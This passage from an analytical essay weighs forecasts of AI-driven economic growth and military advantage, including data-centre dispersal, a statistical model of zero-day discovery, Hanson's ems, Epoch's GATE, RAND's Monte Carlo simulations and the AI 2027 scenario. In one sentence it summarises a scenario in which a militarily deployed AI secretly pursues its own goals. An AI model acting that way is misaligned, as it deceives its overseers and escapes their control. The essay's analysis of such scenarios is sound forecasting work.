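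The owner could spread the chips out. If a brain-sized model needs 1,000 chips with fast links between them, as Shulman suggested, there could be up to 20,000 sites of about one megawatt each. An enemy would need at least 20,000 weapons to hit them all. Karnofsky adds in his Cold Takes essay that a large AI population could occupy a fairly small space, possibly underground, or be split among many hidden sites. But small sites cost more to build and guard, and minds at different sites would find it harder to work together. The sites would still depend on power stations unless each had its own generator and fuel.

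A country that expected a war would probably accept these costs, but one that built its data centres in peacetime to sell cheap AI services would have chosen a few enormous sites near power stations. Its lead in AI would give an enemy a reason to attack those sites early in a war, or before it began.

### AI labour in cyber operations

Cyberattacks need little retooling or transport, so they are the quickest way to turn AI minds into military capacity. Karnofsky's several hundred million copies would be more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and the running case's 20 million would be about ten times. Such comparisons mean little on a battlefield, because minds without bodies can't hold ground, but they are more relevant to cyber operations, where most of the work is skilled thinking.

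Much of this work consists of looking for zero days, flaws in software that its makers and users don't know about. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear site used four of them. In the model that Garfinkel and Dafoe use, a system has N flaws, and the attacker and defender find A and D of them at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender hasn't found it, so the expected number of useful ones, as long as neither side has found them all, is:

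A × (N − D) / N

If there are 1,000 flaws and the attacker and defender each find 100, the attacker has 90 zero days. The attacker has 250 if each side finds 500, but only 90 if each finds 900. If the defender finds all 1,000, the attacker has none, however many minds the attacker uses. More AI labour on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later, as with the ground invasion.

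A lead would be most useful in between. An attacker that had found 900 flaws while the defender had found only 500 would have 450 zero days. But the defender here includes everyone who wants to fix the software, so a country attacked through a widely used program could benefit from fixes made by a company elsewhere.

Copies of similar AI systems may also find the same flaws, just as they make the same forecasting errors. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this would help the defender, who would already have fixed more of the flaws the attacker found. An attacker might therefore gain more from a differently trained model than from another million copies of the one the defender uses.

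The RAND report's long-run outlook is cautiously hopeful. As ScienceBlog explains, attackers now need only one flaw while defenders have to protect everything, but AI could write software with far fewer flaws. But AI systems also give attackers more to target, and an attacker who broke into the AI guarding a network could gain access to the whole network.

A defender that finds a flaw may also struggle to fix it everywhere, because power stations and weapons often run old software that their owners can't easily replace or switch off. If the defender in the example found 900 flaws but repaired them on only half its machines, an attacker that had also found 900 could use 90 of them on the repaired half and all 900 on the rest. For a defender with millions of AI minds, installing repairs could take much longer than writing them.

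## Combining the steps into a scenario and testing it

Several researchers have combined steps like these into scenarios. Their results range from an economy that doubles every few weeks to one that grows by about 5% a year, mostly because each author calculates some of the steps and assumes the rest.

### Copied workers in a competitive market

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) applies standard economics to a world full of cheap brain emulations, which he calls ems. He assumes that owners can copy ems at will, that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated.

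Owners would keep making copies until one more em earned little more than it cost. Hanson estimates that once ems of about 1,000 different people compete for jobs, almost all wages will fall to within a factor of four of the price of hardware and utilities. In the running case, a $30,000 chip that lasts five years costs about 80 cents an hour, including its electricity. Hanson's rule would put the wage at about $3 at most, far below the $27 calculated earlier for an elasticity of 0.5. At $27 an hour, owners would keep adding minds well beyond 20 million. If the rest of the economy stayed the same, they would stop at about 240 million, when the wage had fallen to 80 cents.

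The em economy also grows quickly, because factories can make workers as fast as they make machines. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson's baseline is that the economy doubles at least every month. Doubling monthly would make it about 17 million times larger in two years. He bases this on how long factories now take to produce their own weight in goods, and on the jumps in growth when farming replaced foraging and industry replaced farming. Both are weak evidence. A factory can produce its own weight in a few weeks only because other factories, mines and power stations supply it, and two historical jumps are too few to establish a trend.

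Hanson discusses whether ems would fight more wars but doesn't estimate the size of their forces. He also says little about biological humans. A critic at the economics website Econlib (2016) estimated that around 2% of the book is about them. Hanson writes for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that humans would have to retire but would be rich as a group.

The book's biggest assumption, that ems would arrive when other AI was less than halfway to human ability, now looks doubtful because AI software has advanced much further than brain emulation. Hanson's reasoning about wages still holds, since it applies to any worker that owners can copy, but his predictions about the ems' religion and love lives do not. Those predictions were uncertain even for ems, because employers might copy only humble workaholics with little personal life, according to another Econlib (2016) article.

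### Linking compute, automation and growth

*GATE* (2025), a technical paper from Epoch AI, describes a computer model that follows money from investment to chips, from chips to automated work, and from there back to investment. Its inputs include the cost of chips, the returns to hardware and software research, and the training compute needed to automate all work. For each task i, the number of "digital workers" is:

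N_i = C_i / R_i

C_i is the compute used to run that task, and R_i is the compute one worker needs for it. The running case divides total compute by compute per mind, and here we do the same division separately for each task. Harder tasks need more compute per worker. Training a larger model allows AI workers to do more tasks but leaves fewer chips to run them.

The tasks are complements, so the ones AI can't yet do limit output. At the default elasticity of substitution between tasks, about 0.6, automating 30% of them could raise the economy's total labour input at most 2.5-fold, even if digital workers were unlimited and everyone they replaced moved to other tasks.

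Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth in the default run can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. For growth to exceed 30%, AI must be able to do 50% to 70% of tasks. But a 2.5-fold rise in labour would support only about five years of 20% growth, so automation would have to continue for the boom to last. In another version, where investors are uncertain, developers capture only part of the value of their research, and displaced workers can't change jobs, growth was still 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks.

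These figures are less reliable than the general pattern. The default run has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, explains that software in the model can replace people at every task without robots. The model also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which on its own would make growth too slow. It has no competing companies or countries, so it can't show how long one country's lead would last.

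### A thousand simulated economies

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a RAND report, compares two extreme futures from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people. In Agent World, it can replace them in production and research. Output in each is:

Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (H + ω × N))^(1−α)

K is capital, A is technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, and α is 0.35. N depends on investment in compute and on how many agents each unit of compute supports.

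Nobody knows most of the AI-related inputs, so Sytsma used a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer drew a random value for each uncertain input from a range he had chosen, calculated the result, and repeated the process 1,000 times. He let ω vary from 1 to 10, investment in compute from 0.3% to 10% of output, and the number of agents per unit of compute by a factor of 1,000. The spread of results shows how much these uncertainties matter, but not how likely each future is, because different ranges would have produced a different spread.

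| | Mean growth a year | Median growth a year | Mean output in 2045, with Tool World = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55 |

A few explosive runs account for much of the 3.55. A typical run is closer to about 1.7, which is how many times as large an economy would be after twenty years of growth at 4.6% instead of 2.0%. In about 2% of runs, Agent World ended up slightly smaller than Tool World because its agents were few and not very productive.

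The number of agents per unit of compute explained more of the difference in growth than any other input. Investment in compute and the agents' research ability also mattered a lot. Sytsma found that Agent World grew at least 25 percentage points faster than Tool World by 2045 where agents made up 90% or more of researchers, but only slightly faster where they made up less than a quarter. He suggests that adopting AI gradually may therefore capture little of the benefit. That doesn't quite follow, because the runs with the most AI researchers also had capable agents that needed little compute, which would have sped up growth in other ways.

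Sytsma leaves out rival countries, war and the disruption of replacing workers, and he doesn't check whether there would be enough energy to run the agents. Some runs have thousands of agents per person. At 400 watts per agent, even 1,000 agents for each of America's 135 million full-time workers would need 54 terawatts, about 15 times the world's present electricity output. The most explosive runs would probably have hit the energy limit before reaching such numbers.

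### A forecast told as a story

*AI 2027*, published in 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, describes one possible future step by step. A fictional company, OpenBrain, trains a model called Agent-1 with 4 × 10^27 operations, about 200 times as many as GPT-4 needed. Its rivals are three to nine months behind. In 2027, OpenBrain's coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, this leads to superintelligence by early 2028 and the automation of most of the economy by about 2029. China steals the leading model and stays close behind. In one version, the US government deploys AI throughout its armed forces and rapidly builds robots, while the AI secretly pursues its own goals.

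Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes limits on AI progress, such as compute, from limits on automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories. If both are severe, AI and the economy improve slowly together. The *AI 2027* scenario moves faster because AI research overcomes the limits on AI progress within months, and superintelligent systems then work on the limits on automation.

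That second stage is hard to reconcile with estimates of robot production. Even Denain and Rivière's highest estimate, 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, would add at most the work of 44 million people each year. Automating most of the economy by 2029 would require superintelligent planners to find much faster ways of making machines.

A story also has to be specific where a model can give a range. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario was meant to be the most plausible story possible at that level of detail, and that each added detail makes the whole less likely. If ten events each have an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the scenario's timing is roughly their single most likely outcome and that their median date is somewhat later.

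A scenario with the same starting point can also unfold much more slowly. In one from the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, companies need extensive customisation and staff training before they can use AI, and investors lose patience and stop funding huge new facilities for training AI. Investors had not stopped by 2026, when the computing power of AI chips sold was still growing about 2.5-fold a year.

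### Changing one assumption at a time

In the running case, the effect of the AI population on output depends heavily on how easily AI minds can replace other inputs. Carlsmith's range for the compute per mind gives a population of between 200,000 and 2 billion minds. If nothing else grows, output ranges from 1.0 to 1.7 times today's at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and from 1.0 to 7.0 times at an elasticity of 1. The population would matter nearly as much as its 10,000-fold range suggests only if AI minds could replace every other input, in which case output would range from 1.0 to 53 times today's.

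Now suppose that robots provide physical labour and that all inputs grow together at Binder's rate of 0.59 a year. The starting point is 20 million minds, an elasticity of 0.5 and a rival that begins one year later with the same resources. After five years, output is:

1.29 × e^(0.59 × 5) ≈ 25 times today's

The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column compares the leader's output with the rival's once both are growing.

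| Assumption changed | Range | Output after five years | Leader's output, with the rival's = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 25 | 1.8 |
| Compute per mind | 10^17 to 10^13 FLOP/s | 19 to 32 | 1.8 |
| Elasticity | 0.5 to perfect substitutes | 25 to 29 | 1.8 |
| Delay before growth starts in both countries | 2 years to none | 8 to 25 | 1.8 |
| Growth rate | 0.32 to 1 a year | 6 to 190 | 1.4 to 2.7 |
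| Length of lead | 3 months to 2 years | 25 | 1.2 to 3.3 |

The growth rate has by far the largest effect on output. The leader's advantage depends on the growth rate multiplied by the length of the lead, so uncertainties in the two compound. The leader produces 8% more than its rival with the slowest growth and a three-month lead, and 7.4 times as much with the fastest growth and a two-year lead.

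Compute per mind doesn't affect the last column because both countries use equally efficient software. If one needed 10^13 FLOP/s per mind and the other 10^17, the first would have 10,000 times as many minds on the same chips, and could use them to speed up its research. The number of agents per unit of compute matters so much in Sytsma's simulations because his agents also do research, so having more of them raises the growth rate. In the table, the growth rate comes from Binder's estimates of how fast machines can make more machines, and the number of minds doesn't affect it.

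### How to check a published scenario

The following checks need little more than a calculator:

1. **Recalculate the main result.** Compare the mean with the median, as with Sytsma's 3.55, and see whether a small change in the inputs changes the answer a lot. Epoch AI recommends making such small changes in GATE, because its solver sometimes fails to find the best solution and produces odd results.

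2. **Add up every use of compute and energy.** A scenario that gives each person both Shulman's 50,000 minds and his 10,000 robots, for example, has used the same megawatt twice. GATE avoids this mistake with compute by requiring that training and running AI together use no more than the total available.

3. **Look for today's wages.** Potlogea and Ho explain GATE's huge investments partly by the world's $50 trillion a year of labour income, much of which would go to AI under full automation. But wages would fall as labour became abundant. In the running case at an elasticity of 0.5, the amount of cognitive work rises 2.3-fold while the total paid for it falls by about a quarter. GATE itself calculates output from tasks, so the problem is with the explanation and not necessarily with the model.

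4. **Separate limits from forecasts.** Shulman's 50 trillion minds per person is an estimate of what the solar system's energy could support. To turn it into a forecast, someone would have to say when people would build that much hardware, how they would pay for it and why they would want it.

5. **Ask whether the growth rate is a maximum.** Binder's 0.59 a year, for example, falls to 0.32 once people consume part of the output. GATE has a similar problem, because a single planner chooses the best investments for society as a whole. For 2025 the planner chose to invest $25 trillion in AI, about 50 times the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate data centres.

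6. **Convert output into force separately.** An Agent World country with 3.55 times its rival's output doesn't necessarily have 3.55 times the weapons. If it spent 2% of output on defence and the rival spent 7%, they would spend almost the same amount. The leader would also need time to convert its factories, and it would still face the rival's nuclear weapons.

The mistakes can compound. Suppose chips are counted twice in a scenario that runs for ten years with a maximum growth rate of 0.59 instead of 0.32. The double counting inflates the number of minds by a factor of 2, and the higher growth rate by a further factor of 15.

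### When the premise might hold

Forecasts of when AI will be able to replace skilled workers refer to quite different events:

| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Median of mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, April 2026 | First "general AI system" | Median of 2032 |
| Survey of computer scientists, 2023 | Machines outperform people at all cognitive and physical tasks | 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2047 |

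The first date comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and the other two appear in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026). Only the survey's event clearly includes the physical work that this estimate assumes machines can do, so the events in the table could happen many years apart even if every forecast is correct.

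If AI took over skilled office work in 2032 but robots couldn't do most physical work until 2047, AI minds would be plentiful and physical labour scarce for 15 years. At first, output could rise by at most 67%, as in the running case. Further growth would have to come from ordinary investment, whatever the AI minds invented, and people working under AI direction.

Earlier forecasts have often underestimated how quickly AI would advance. O'Neill and colleagues note that the Metaculus median for a general AI system was 2062 in 2020, and it moved 30 years closer in about six years. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario correctly anticipated chatbots, models that reason step by step, and controls on chip exports, according to Kokotajlo and his colleagues. They chose which successes to mention, so this isn't an independent assessment. After previously pushing his dates later, Kokotajlo moved his median for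 automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in early 2026. The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly again later that year.

*AI 2027* was roughly right about one of its main steps. It predicted that coding agents would substantially speed up AI research in 2027, and METR estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast as before. The later steps, in which AI research quickly produces superintelligence and machines take over the economy, remain untested.

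Sceptics have a better record on how quickly AI changes the economy. In Demirer and colleagues' data, most of the gain in coding never reached released software. Investors also spent far less on AI in 2025 than GATE's planner would have. Potlogea and Ho suggest several possible reasons for the gap, including fear of regulation and taxes, and the cost of robots, which the model leaves out. They conclude that people shouldn't be confident that explosive growth will happen or that it won't.

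The low forecasts are also weaker evidence about the premise than they appear. Potlogea and Ho cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise US output by less than 2% over ten years. O'Neill and colleagues point out that such forecasts consider only models about as capable as GPT-4, while the high ones assume AGI that improves itself. Acemoglu's forecast could be right about AI like today's and still be weak evidence about an economy in which machines do all the work.

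### Observations that would separate the models

Some of these disagreements should become easier to settle before full automation arrives:

| What to measure | Result that would favour slower growth | Result that would favour faster growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' revenue each time the compute running AI doubles | Rises by about 15%, as in the computer industry's past | Nearly doubles, as Shulman expects |
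| Software progress at a developer whose compute has stopped growing | Slows, because researchers need more experiments | Keeps accelerating, as in *AI 2027* |
| Economic growth when AI can do 30% to 40% of tasks | Stays near 2%, as Clancy expects | Reaches 12% or more, as in GATE |
| Time for robot factories and their suppliers to double their own capacity | A year or more, as in Binder's model | A few weeks, as Hanson expects |

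The first is the easiest to measure, but the figure should cover the whole industry, because one company's revenue can rise when it takes customers from a competitor. Measuring the second would require an AI developer to publish its research compute, or to hold it fixed for one team as an experiment. Measuring the third requires agreeing on what counts as a task, and counting what AI can do separately from what firms use it for.

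Chip supply will affect all four. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that compute and investment can keep growing exponentially until 2030. It lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons growth might slow, and the automation of research as a reason it might speed up. If investors withdrew, the number of AI minds would grow more slowly, but that would be poor evidence that the minds were less useful than expected. It would be better evidence if companies left chips idle because the remaining work was worth less than the electricity.
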